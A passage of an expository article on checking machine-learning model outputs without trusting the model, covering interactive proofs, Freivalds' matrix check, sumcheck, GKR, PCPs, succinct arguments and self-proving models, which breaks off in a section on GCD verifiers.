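# Verifying a Model's Outputs Without Trusting the Model: Complexity-Theoretic Foundations and a Comparison with Auditing, Interpretability and Other Checks

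## What it means to check an answer without trusting the model that gave it

Output verification means deciding whether to accept a particular answer from a machine-learning model without assuming that the model, or the company that runs it, is accurate or honest. Its theory comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication a problem needs. The central idea, which dates from the 1980s, is that a weak party can check the work of a powerful party it does not trust if the powerful party supplies evidence in the right form.

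*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example. Bob is studying for an algebra exam and asks a language model a question he cannot solve. The model answers 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Should he believe this answer?

Bob can't conclude from the model's benchmark score that its answer to his question is right, because the score is an average. A model has accuracy α if it correctly answers a random question from some fixed distribution with probability at least α. Bob has one question, and he did not draw it at random. Suppose that a tenth of the benchmark questions involve a square root, and that the model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. It scores 90%, but if Bob's question involves a square root, the answer is certain to be wrong. His exam may also contain types of question that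 the benchmark lacks, in which case even the model's average accuracy may be different on the exam.

Accuracy is an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including rare ones and ones an adversary picks. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) treats the two as different senses of trusting a model. One can test that the model is 99% accurate on a distribution of inputs, or ask whether a particular output y is correct for a given input x.

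Bob could ask the model to explain itself, but Amit and colleagues warn that a model may argue persuasively for a wrong answer or fail to justify a right one. Sometimes he can do better by checking the answer directly. If he asks for a root of x² − 40x − 84 = 0 and the model answers 42, he can substitute it and get 1,764 − 1,680 − 84 = 0. This shows that the answer is right, regardless of the model's score or training. But if he asks how many primes there are below 900 million, he can't check the model's answer from the number alone, so he needs the model to send something more.

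### Written proofs

The theory involves a prover and a verifier. The prover, here usually the model or its owner, is the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim and supports it. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. In the setting of Amit and colleagues, the verifier is a simple program written by hand and run on a machine the user trusts. It is not trained, and a mathematical proof bounds how often it can err.

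The simplest kind of proof is a document. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026) gives the example of factorization. The prover claims that 8,051 is the product of two primes and sends 83 and 97. The verifier multiplies them, and should also run a standard test that each is prime, because a prover could otherwise support the false claim that 60 is a product of two primes by sending 4 and 15. Both steps stay fast for numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of such numbers. All of output verification depends on gaps like this one between the work of checking an answer and the work of finding it.

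Problems whose true instances have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the complexity class NP. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A proof system for such a problem has two properties:

- Completeness: every true claim has a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: no false claim has a proof that the verifier accepts.

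However, some claims have no obvious written proof that is short enough to check. A prover can show that two networks are the same up to a relabelling of their n nodes by writing down the relabelling. But if the networks are different, the obvious proof would have to rule out all n! relabellings, which would make it too long for any verifier to read.

### Interactive proofs, with one worked example

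*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) widened the notion of proof by letting the verifier toss coins and exchange messages with the prover over several rounds, but the verifier must tolerate a small chance of error. The claims provable in this way form a very large class, PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

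For a model's output, Amit and colleagues state the two properties as follows. Write F*(x) for the correct answer to input x.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover with which, for every x, the verifier accepts the pair (x, F*(x)) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y ≠ F*(x), the verifier accepts (x, y) with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. "Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's program. The probability comes from the protocol's coin tosses, not from the choice of question, so the bound holds whatever Bob asks. Goldwasser and colleagues write in the 1989 paper that the verifier need trust only the randomness of its own coins. The verifier must also use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the whole computation itself.

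The standard small example concerns squares in modular arithmetic, where one keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number N. A number y that shares no factor with N is a quadratic residue mod N if y = x² mod N for some x. Take N = 77. Since 10² = 100 leaves remainder 23, the number 23 is a quadratic residue mod 77. For a large N whose factors are secret, nobody knows an efficient way to tell residues from non-residues in general. The prover could simply send the square root x. The interactive protocol convinces the verifier without revealing x, and each round goes like this:

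1. The prover picks a random r that shares no factor with N and sends u = r² mod N.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, b = 0 or b = 1.
3. If b = 0, the prover sends z = r. If b = 1, the prover sends z = r·x mod N.
4. The verifier checks that z² = u when b = 0, or that z² = u·y when b = 1, in both cases mod N. It also checks that u and z share no factor with N.

With N = 77, y = 23, x = 10 and r = 6, the prover sends u = 36. For b = 0 it sends 6, whose square is 36. For b = 1 it sends 60, and both 60² and 36 × 23 leave remainder 58 when divided by 77. An honest prover always passes, a property called completeness.

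Now suppose that y is not a quadratic residue. If a cheating prover could answer both challenges for the same u, it would have a z₀ with z₀² = u and a z₁ with z₁² = u·y. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (z₁/z₀)² = y, which would make y a quadratic residue. So for any u it sends, the prover can answer at most one of the two challenges, and because a coin flip picks the challenge, it passes the round with probability at most 1/2.

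A cheating prover can succeed with probability exactly 1/2. The number 6 has no square root mod 77, but a prover who bets on b = 1 can send u = 52 and then z = 2, which passes because 52 × 6 = 312 leaves remainder 4, which is 2². If the coin gives b = 0, the prover has no valid reply, since 52 has no square root mod 77. The check therefore depends on the prover sending u before learning the coin, because a prover that knew b in advance could always pass.

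Soundness depends on the verifier's exact program, and omitting even one line can remove it. Without the check for common factors in step 4, for example, a prover could send u = 0 and z = 0 in every round and pass both tests for any y. The division in the argument above requires invertible numbers, and the 1989 protocol has the verifier test for this.

A soundness error of 1/2 is too high to be useful, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the protocol. It runs k rounds, tosses a fresh coin in each, and accepts only if the prover passes them all. The prover cannot predict the next coin from earlier rounds, so the bounds multiply and the soundness error falls to at most 2^−k, which is below one in a million after twenty rounds. In protocols where an honest prover also fails occasionally, the verifier repeats and takes a majority vote instead, which also reduces the error exponentially.

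The soundness error s bounds the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, not the chance that an accepted claim is false. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and always proves its right answers, and the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 1/2. Then about 5% of accepted answers are wrong (0.05 out of 0.95). With s = 2^−20, the figure is about one in ten million. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose verifier rejects an answer should generate a new one or find a better model. Over t attempts at false claims, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one can rise to about t times s. For a thousand attempts at s = 2^−20, this is still under one in a thousand, but a user who plans to retry many times should choose k with that in mind.

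Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance, because the answer may be wrong or the prover may have failed to prove a right one. Learned models will often fail in this second way, since completeness guarantees only that some honest prover can convince the verifier of a right answer, and the model may not be such a prover.

### Arguments, zero knowledge and access

Many practical systems use arguments, which are proof systems that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, under a cryptographic assumption. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one takes an enormous amount of computation, typically as much as breaking a cryptosystem (Thaler, 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). This weaker guarantee is probably acceptable for a user checking a model's answer, as long as the assumption holds.

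The quadratic-residue protocol is also zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. To see why, suppose the verifier tries to produce a convincing record of the conversation without the prover. It guesses the coin b in advance, picks a random z, and sets u = z² if the guess is 0 or u = z²/y if the guess is 1. If the coin then comes out differently, it discards the attempt. About half the attempts survive, and their records have exactly the same distribution as records of real conversations. Since the verifier could have made such a record alone, a real record reveals nothing to it about x. An owner who wants to prove something about a model while keeping the model secret needs this property.

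If anyone can fabricate the record, the record alone is not evidence to a third party. Thaler notes that a reader can copy a written proof and use it to convince someone else, but the transcript of an interactive proof convinces only people who trust that the verifier's challenges were unpredictable.

A verifier has black-box access to a model if it can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access if it can read the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Interactive proofs need only black-box access because their soundness holds for every possible prover, however it works internally.

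### Spot checks

Some claims consist of many separate items, such as the steps of a long calculation or the blocks of a stored file, and a verifier can check a random sample of them. If a fraction f of the items is wrong and the verifier checks q items at random, it misses every wrong one with probability (1 − f)^q. If 1% of the items are wrong and the verifier checks 300, this probability is about 5%.

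*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, applies the calculation to a client who keeps a file on an untrusted server. If the server has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with probability above 99%. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction corrupted and hardly at all on the size of the file, so sampling works well for large files too.

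Its weakness is that the cheat chooses f. If only one block in the 10,000 is bad, the same 460 checks miss it about 95% of the time, and one bad block can ruin a file, just as one false step can ruin a calculation. The quadratic-residue protocol avoids this problem because every round has at least an even chance of exposing a false claim. Ateniese and colleagues fix the weakness by storing the file in a redundant code. The client can then repair small damage, and any damage too large to repair must affect many blocks, so sampling is likely to catch it. Some proof systems use a similar idea. Thaler describes proofs in a mildly redundant format that a reader can check with high confidence by looking at only a few symbols.

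A benchmark is also a spot check. A model that errs on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random ones without a mistake, so a perfect run of 300 is fair evidence that the error rate is not much above 1%. But that rate is an average, and the model may still get Bob's question wrong.

### Four different claims

People use "verification" for checks on at least four different claims, and a check on one of them may do little for the others. In Bob's case they come apart like this:

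| Claim | What Bob would learn about "42" | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| This output is correct | 42 is the answer to his question | Which model produced it, and how that model does on other questions |
| This output came from the stated model | The advertised model produced 42, and not a cheaper substitute | Whether 42 is right |
| The model behaves well on average | Questions like the benchmark's get right answers at the stated rate | Whether his question is one of the exceptions |
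| The model's internals work in a stated way | The model reached 42 by a mechanism of a certain kind | Whether that mechanism gives the right answer here, unless the claim covers it |

The first two are the easiest to confuse, because cryptographers describe both as proving that a computation is correct. In Thaler's example, a business asks a cloud provider to run a program on its data, and an interactive proof guarantees that the result is what the program outputs. If the program sorts a list, that result is a properly sorted list. But a language model can output a wrong root even when it is run faithfully. So even if Bob has a valid proof that the advertised model produced 42, his only evidence that 42 is correct is the model's 90% score.

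The lecture notes by Goldwasser and colleagues list properties that a client may want to verify in a model someone else has trained, including accuracy, correctness, robustness, fairness and safety. Accuracy is explicitly an average over a benchmark, and the notes describe robustness in terms of performance after the distribution of inputs has shifted. Amit and colleagues also distinguish average performance from the correctness of individual outputs. Their models prove that individual outputs are correct, whereas in earlier protocols a learner proves that its model is accurate on average.

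Proving that a single output is correct requires the most from whoever sets up the check. The verifier has to be sound for a particular F*, so someone must first write a specification, a formal statement of what counts as a correct output. The specification for a root of a polynomial takes one line. Paradise points out that in machine learning we may not know the target function and may have only examples of its values. For something like a good summary of a contract, nobody has yet written the definition a verifier would need.

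## How a weak verifier checks a computation it could not carry out

Once someone has written a specification as a program, the obvious way to check a model's answer is to run the program and compare results. A user without the computing power to run it needs a check that takes less computation. For a few problems, such a check requires only the answer from the prover. Matrix multiplication is the standard example.

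### Freivalds' check

Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions, so for n = 10,000 it takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. The fastest known algorithm needs only about n^2.373 operations for very large n, but Thaler notes that it is not practical. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product without computing it:

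1. Pick a vector r of n random bits.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if A(Br) = Cr.

Each trial takes three matrix-vector multiplications (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Each multiplication takes about 2n² operations, so for n = 10,000 a trial takes about 6 × 10^8 operations and twenty trials take about 1.2 × 10^10. This is under 1% of the number needed to multiply the matrices.

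A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is d times r_j plus a sum that does not involve r_j. Whatever the other random bits are, this total can be zero for at most one of the two values of r_j. So a trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million.

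For example, let A have rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). The true product has rows (0, 4) and (2, 0). Suppose the prover sends a matrix C with rows (0, 4) and (2, 1). With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (0, 2), so the verifier misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the verifier gets A(Br) = (4, 0) but Cr = (4, 1), and rejects.

Multiplying by r combines all the entries in a row, so even one wrong entry has at least a 50% chance of being detected. A spot check of a few entries would miss an error anywhere else.

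The verifier can also reduce the chance of missing an error by drawing from a larger range of numbers. In Thaler's version, the matrices contain numbers modulo a prime p, and the verifier picks a random number t and sets r = (1, t, t², …, t^(n−1)). Each entry of Dr is then a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so a single trial misses an error with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For n = 10,000 and p near 2^61, this is below 10^−14. The same fact about roots makes the interactive protocols below sound.

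### Checking a program by questioning it

Freivalds' check depends on a special property of matrix products. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed a more general approach, in which the verifier tests a program's answer by asking the same program other questions. A program P is supposed to compute a function f, and the user wants to know whether P(x) is right. A program checker for f has to satisfy two conditions:

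- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs.

The checker must also do less work than computing f requires, not counting the time P takes to answer. This prevents the checker from being just a second program for f, which might contain the same bug.

One checker tests a program P's claim that two networks, G and H, are different under every relabelling of their nodes. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, randomly shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks P whether the result matches G up to relabelling. If the networks are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled copy has the same distribution whichever network the coin chose, so P's answer agrees with the coin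 only half the time. A false claim of difference therefore passes all twenty rounds of a twenty-round test with probability about one in a million, and the checker doesn't have to examine all n! relabellings of the n nodes.

If P classifies the networks as the same, the checker uses P to find the relabelling. It attaches a distinctive tail to one node of G and tries the same tail on each node of H until P again classifies the networks as the same. It repeats this for each remaining node, then checks the complete relabelling directly.

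This approach is attractive for checking a model because the prover never has to do anything harder than the original task. But the first condition only protects programs that are correct everywhere. A model that errs independently on 10% of questions would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time, so a strict checker would reject most of its correct answers. The checker could ask more questions and tolerate some mistakes, since 90% agreement with the coin is still easy to tell from 50%. Blum and Kannan also treat P as a fixed function, whose answer to one question cannot depend on earlier questions. A chatbot that remembers the conversation doesn't fit this description, and some checkers lose their guarantee against such a prover. The network check still works, because even a prover with a perfect memory can't predict a new coin flip.

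One can also require programs to justify their answers. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of Mathematica 4.2, which returned x = 2 for a problem whose constraints required x to equal both 1 and 2. The slides propose that programs return a witness with each answer, which a simple checker can examine. A program claiming that nobody can colour a network's nodes with two colours so that neighbours always differ could return a loop with an odd number of nodes. Such witnesses are the written proofs of the class NP, so this method works only where short witnesses exist.

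### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992 by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets a verifier check a sum with far too many terms for it to add up itself. The terms are the values of a polynomial g in v variables at every combination of zeros and ones. There are 2^v combinations, so 60 variables give about 10^18 terms. Thaler calls the protocol the most important tool in the design of efficient interactive proofs.

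The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the numbers from 0 to p − 1 modulo a prime p, where one can divide by anything except 0. Thaler's example is the polynomial

g(x1, x2, x3) = 2x1³ + x1x3 + x2x3.

The polynomial has eight values when each variable is set to 0 or 1. They add up to 12, and the prover claims this total. We work modulo p = 101, which is large enough that none of the numbers below wraps around. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number.

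1. The prover adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3, leaving x1 as a variable X. It sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier evaluates this at 0 and 1, gets 1 + 11 = 12, and is satisfied that it agrees with the claim. It then picks a random challenge, 2. At X = 2 the polynomial equals 69, so the prover must now show that g(2, x2, x3) adds up to 69 over the four remaining settings.
2. The prover sends 34 + X, the sum of g(2, X, x3) over x3 = 0 and x3 = 1. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69 and picks the challenge 3. The running claim is now 37.
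3. The prover sends 16 + 5X, which is g(2, 3, X). The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks the challenge 6. The running claim is now 46.
4. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) for itself. It gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. It can't send the true first polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. It might instead send 8X³ + 3X + 1, which passes because 1 + 12 = 13. But at the challenge 2, this polynomial equals 71 and the true one equals 69, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It could then send 34 + 3X, which passes because 34 + 37 = 71. This polynomial equals 43 at the challenge 3, so the prover could next send 16 + 11X, which passes because 16 + 27 = 43. That one equals 82 at the challenge 6, but the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46 and rejects. Only this final check fails, and MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture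 notes, uses a similar example to show that the last check is essential.

A cheating prover can avoid detection only if, in some round, the random challenge lands on a point where its false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference has at most d roots. In the example, the first polynomial has degree 3 and the other two have degree 1, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5%. In general, for v variables and degree at most d in each, the soundness error is at most v·d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Thaler says that practical systems use fields with between 2^128 and 2^256 elements. With 2^128 elements, the error in the example would be about 10^−38 after a single run, so the protocol would not need to be repeated as the quadratic-residue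 protocol does.

As in that protocol, the prover must commit to each polynomial before it sees the challenge. The verifier must also check each polynomial's degree. Without this check, a prover could support the false total of 13 by sending a polynomial of degree 100 whose value is one too high at X = 0 and correct everywhere else. For 100 of the 101 possible challenges, the prover would then have only a true claim left to prove, and could do so honestly.

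*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) gives a proof of soundness that a computer can check, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof confirms that the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the field size. It covers the protocol on paper, but a programmer can still implement the protocol wrongly.

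The verifier handles v short messages and evaluates g once. With three variables, adding up the eight terms directly would be easier, but with 60 variables, the verifier replaces about 10^18 evaluations with 60 rounds and one evaluation. When the degrees are small, the number of times the prover evaluates g is within a constant factor of 2^v, roughly as many as it would need just to compute the sum.

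### From sums to every problem in PSPACE

Few users want to know the sum of a polynomial over zeros and ones. Sumcheck is useful because many other questions translate into such sums. The translation, called arithmetization, replaces logical operations with arithmetic that gives the same results on zeros and ones:

- "y and z" becomes yz.
- "y or z" becomes y + z − yz.
- "not y" becomes 1 − y.

The formula "(x1 or x2) and not x3" becomes the polynomial (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x3), which equals 1 at every setting of zeros and ones that makes the formula true and 0 at every other such setting. Its sum over all eight settings is 3, the number of solutions. So a prover can use sumcheck to prove how many solutions a formula has. For a formula with n variables, the field needs more than 2^n elements, since otherwise the count could wrap around.

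The polynomial also has values at numbers like 2, 3 and 6, where the original formula is undefined. The verifier uses these extra values to catch a cheating prover. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere in a large field, whereas two different logical formulas may disagree at only one of the 2^n settings of their variables.

For a formula with S symbols, Thaler gives a verifier time proportional to S and a soundness error of at most S/|F|. The prover can show that a formula has no solutions by proving that the count is zero. Nobody knows a way to write a short proof of this for every such formula.

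PSPACE contains harder questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. One can write these as formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x1 there is an x2 such that for every x3 ...". In the corresponding polynomial, "for every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" combines the two values as "or" does. However, each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree, so after n of them the prover's messages could be exponentially long. Shamir found a way to avoid this, and Shen later simplified it by adding rounds that reduce the degree, using the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

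The result is the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier and PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. Goldwasser and colleagues credit it to Shamir, who built on the techniques of Lund and colleagues. No problem outside PSPACE has such an interactive proof, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out the best strategy for any prover by going through all the conversations and reusing its memory.

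### Why polynomial time is too coarse a measure

A serious drawback of using IP = PSPACE to check a model is that even an honest prover may need exponential time. Proving how many solutions a formula with n variables has takes the prover about S² × 2^n steps, and 2^n is already about 10^30 when n is 100. According to the MIT notes, proving the result of a computation that uses M bits of memory takes the prover in Shamir's protocol at least 2^(M log M) steps, even if the computation itself is fast. For 1,000 bits of memory, this is roughly 2^10,000 steps, more than any model will ever carry out.

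Goldreich's survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* concludes that if the honest prover must run in polynomial time, the verifier needs a tighter limit, such as time almost proportional to the length of the input. If the verifier could also use any polynomial amount of time, it could solve the problem without help, by running the honest prover's part as well as its own.

Complexity classes do not show this difference because they count every polynomial as fast. Consider an input of a million symbols and a machine that performs a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about 32 years, one that takes n² steps needs about 17 minutes, and one that takes n log n steps needs about a fiftieth of a second. All three run in polynomial time. Freivalds' check reduces a verifier's work from n³ operations to about n², a large saving for the user that does not change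 the complexity class. A verifier is worth having only if checking, including reading the prover's messages, takes less work than the computation itself.

### Doubly efficient proofs

A proof system is doubly efficient if its honest prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier runs much faster. In the MIT notes' definition, for a computation of T steps on an input of length n, the prover's time should be polynomial in T and preferably proportional to it. The verifier's time should ideally be close to n plus a small power of log T. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power, so the time limit applies only to the honest prover.

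Thaler's first example is counting the triangles in a network, which are groups of three nodes all joined to each other. Each node has a label made of bits, and f(x, y) is 1 if nodes x and y are joined and 0 otherwise. The sum of f(x, y)·f(y, z)·f(x, z) over all ordered triples of nodes counts each triangle six times. Sumcheck requires a polynomial that agrees with f when every variable is 0 or 1. Exactly one such polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable, and it is called the multilinear extension of f. For a network of two joined nodes, labelled 0 and 1, the multilinear extension of f(a, b) is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

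With 10,000 nodes, each label takes 14 bits. The sum has 42 variables, so there are 42 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. At the end, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a random point, which takes time proportional to the size of the table, about 10^8 entries. Simply counting through all triples takes time proportional to n³, and so does the prover's work after some optimisation.

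Interaction also improves on Freivalds' check when the user doesn't need the whole matrix C. Freivalds' verifier has to receive all 10^8 entries, but many programs multiply matrices only as a step towards a single number. Thaler describes a sumcheck protocol in which the prover sends only a few numbers per matrix product, a count proportional to log n. The prover can compute the product by any method, and the proof then adds work proportional to n², which in practice slows the prover by a fraction of a percent.

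In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating Computation*, extended doubly efficient proofs to a wide class of computations. They write the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers, in which each layer uses the results of the one below. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of layers. Their protocol, known as GKR, works down from the output:

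1. The prover states the output, which the verifier turns into a claim about the top layer's multilinear extension at a random point.
2. The value at this point is a sum over gates in the layer below, so the two parties run sumcheck on it.
3. Sumcheck ends with the verifier needing values of the lower layer's extension at random points. It can't compute them, so the prover states them, and the two parties combine them into a single claim about that layer.
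4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input. The verifier can read the input, so it checks the last claim itself.

The verifier never looks at the values of the intermediate gates, but it needs to know how the gates connect. A full wiring diagram would be as long as the computation, so the theorem requires a circuit so regular that a program with very little memory can describe its wiring. In *Delegating Computation*, a handout on the same work, Mašková (2024) states the theorem with a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition reduces. The verifier's memory in this version grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

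Bob can use GKR to check how many primes there are below 900 million. The circuit tests all the 30-bit numbers in parallel and adds up the results in 30 further layers. It has many billions of gates but few layers, and the verifier's time depends mainly on the number of layers. The prover needs time polynomial in the number of gates, which is feasible here with a well-designed prover. If the circuit were the model's own network, the same kind of proof would establish only that the stated model had produced the answer.

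GKR is much less useful for a long computation in which each step depends on the one before. Its circuit could have nearly as many layers as the computation has steps, so the verifier would save little. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum gave proofs for polynomial-time computations, however sequential, that use memory below a small power of the input length. These proofs need only a constant number of rounds.

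| Proof system | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's protocol | Those using polynomial memory (M bits) | At least 2^(M log M) | Polynomial in n | Polynomial in n |
| GKR | Circuits with S gates, D layers and regular wiring | Polynomial in S | About n + D, times powers of log S | About D, times powers of log S |
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum | Polynomial time and memory below a small power of n | Polynomial in n | Almost proportional to n | Constant |

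All three need the whole computation in the form of a program or circuit. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results therefore don't carry over directly when the computation calls an oracle, such as a human judge.

### Proofs that a verifier need not read in full

A verifier can also save time by reading only a small part of a long written proof. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) repeats an illustration from *Quanta* magazine, in which a million computer scientists have dinner together and one of them wants to check the bill. Normally she would have to add up every line. But in 1992 two papers by Arora and colleagues showed that the bill can always be rewritten so that a few random queries are enough. The same holds for any written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. This result is the PCP theorem,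 and the rewritten proofs are called probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs.

The rewriting spreads any error over the whole document. Thaler gives an example modulo 11. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. If they are treated as the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x and evaluated at all eleven points, the resulting lists differ in ten places out of eleven, so a reader who compares them at one random point will notice the difference with probability 10/11. A cheating prover may also write something that is not a list of polynomial values, so a PCP verifier has to test for this too. If the claim is false, every document fails the random test with at least a fixed probability, and the verifier repeats the test to reduce the chance of accepting the claim.

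A PCP is at least as long as the proof it replaces, so sending it would take too much communication. The verifier can't just ask the prover for the symbols it needs, because a cheating prover could make up suitable answers after seeing the questions.

Kilian solved this problem with cryptography. His method uses a hash function, which turns any message into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same string. It goes as follows:

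1. The prover writes out the PCP and hashes its symbols in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single string remains. It sends this string, called the root.
2. The verifier picks random positions in the PCP.
3. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, each with the hashes that connect it to the root.
4. The verifier recomputes the hashes, compares the result with the root, and runs the PCP test on the symbols.

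If the PCP has 2^40 symbols, about a trillion, each requested symbol comes with 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes in total. To change a symbol after seeing the verifier's request, the prover would have to find two messages with the same hash. A prover with unlimited computing power could do this, so Kilian's protocol is an argument rather than a proof in the strict sense.

The weaker guarantee allows the messages to be much shorter than the written proof whose existence they establish. ZKProof (2020), a community effort to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, says there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can achieve this for NP statements in general. Arguments with such short messages are called succinct. Many recent ones use sumcheck in place of a classical PCP, with a cryptographic commitment that binds the prover to a polynomial.

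Micali then removed the interaction. In his version the prover computes the verifier's random choices by hashing the root, so it can't predict them before it has fixed the PCP. The argument becomes a single message that, unlike the record of an interactive proof, can convince anyone who checks it later.

But a cheating prover can now make many attempts in private. If a root leads to questions it can't answer, it changes the PCP slightly and hashes again, and the verifier sees only the attempt that works. With a soundness error of 2^−20, about a million attempts would give it a better than even chance of succeeding. Designers therefore need a far smaller error, often around 2^−100 or less, whereas one in a million may be adequate when the verifier asks the questions itself.

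Chen and colleagues say that succinct arguments descended from the work of Kilian and Micali are already widely used in practice. The main overhead is the prover's computation. Thaler estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years even for very short computations, though researchers have since greatly reduced this overhead. In 2022, Woodcock and colleagues found that the prover's overhead still limited the available tools to fairly small computations.

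Mistakes in design and code are another practical risk. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several. In one case, a published description of how to remove the interaction left certain values out of the hash. A prover could then choose those values after learning the questions, which the hash was meant to prevent. The mistake made several implementations vulnerable, even though the underlying interactive protocol was sound.

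## Models trained to prove each answer

Unlike the honest provers in the previous section, an ordinary language model isn't designed to work with a particular verifier, so it may be unable to prove even its correct answers. Amit and colleagues (first circulated in May 2024, published at NeurIPS 2025) propose training self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct.

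### What training can and cannot change

The verifier V must be sound before training starts, and its soundness error s stays the same throughout. Training affects only the model's Verifiability, which is the probability that V accepts after the model generates an answer y to an input x drawn from a fixed distribution μ and V questions the model about y. A model is β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β.

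Verifiability, like accuracy, is an average over inputs, since no learned model will copy the honest prover perfectly. But relying on an average does less harm for Verifiability than for accuracy. If Bob's exam contains questions unlike those in μ, a self-proving model may fail to prove many of its answers and waste Bob's time, but soundness still protects him from accepting wrong ones.

A user can estimate Verifiability without an answer key, by running the model and V on 1,000 typical questions and counting the acceptances. High Verifiability also implies high accuracy. Write α for the probability that y is right. Then

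β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong] ≤ α + s,

so α is at least β − s. One can do slightly better by noting that V can accept a wrong answer only when the model gives one, so the second probability is at most s(1 − α). This yields α ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s). For β = 0.96 and s = 1/2, the simple bound guarantees an accuracy of only 46%, and the sharper one guarantees 92%. With s = 2^−20, both give almost exactly 96%.

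High accuracy does not guarantee high Verifiability. A model that answered every question correctly but followed each answer with random symbols instead of a proof would have 100% accuracy and Verifiability close to 0. Less extreme cases are common, as the experiment below shows, because proving an answer is a separate task from producing it and may be harder.

Amit and colleagues also extend the definition to approximate answers. Suppose Bob asks for the number of primes below 900 million and needs an answer only to within 1,000. The verifier must accept exact answers from an honest prover and, except with probability s, reject answers that are off by more than 1,000. It may accept or reject inexact answers within 1,000. By the same argument, a β-self-proving model gives an answer within the tolerance with probability at least β − s. The extended definition also covers questions with several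 right answers.

### A verifier for greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 252 and 198 it is 18. To prove this, the prover sends two more integers, 4 and −5, and the verifier makes two checks:

1. The integers combine the inputs into the answer: 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.
2. The answer divides both inputs: 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.

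These checks prove that the GCD is 18. Since 18 divides both numbers, the GCD is at least 18. The GCD also divides 252 and 198, so it divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. That difference is 18, so the GCD can't be larger than 18. Mathematicians call 4 and −5 Bézout coefficients, and every pair of positive whole numbers has some.

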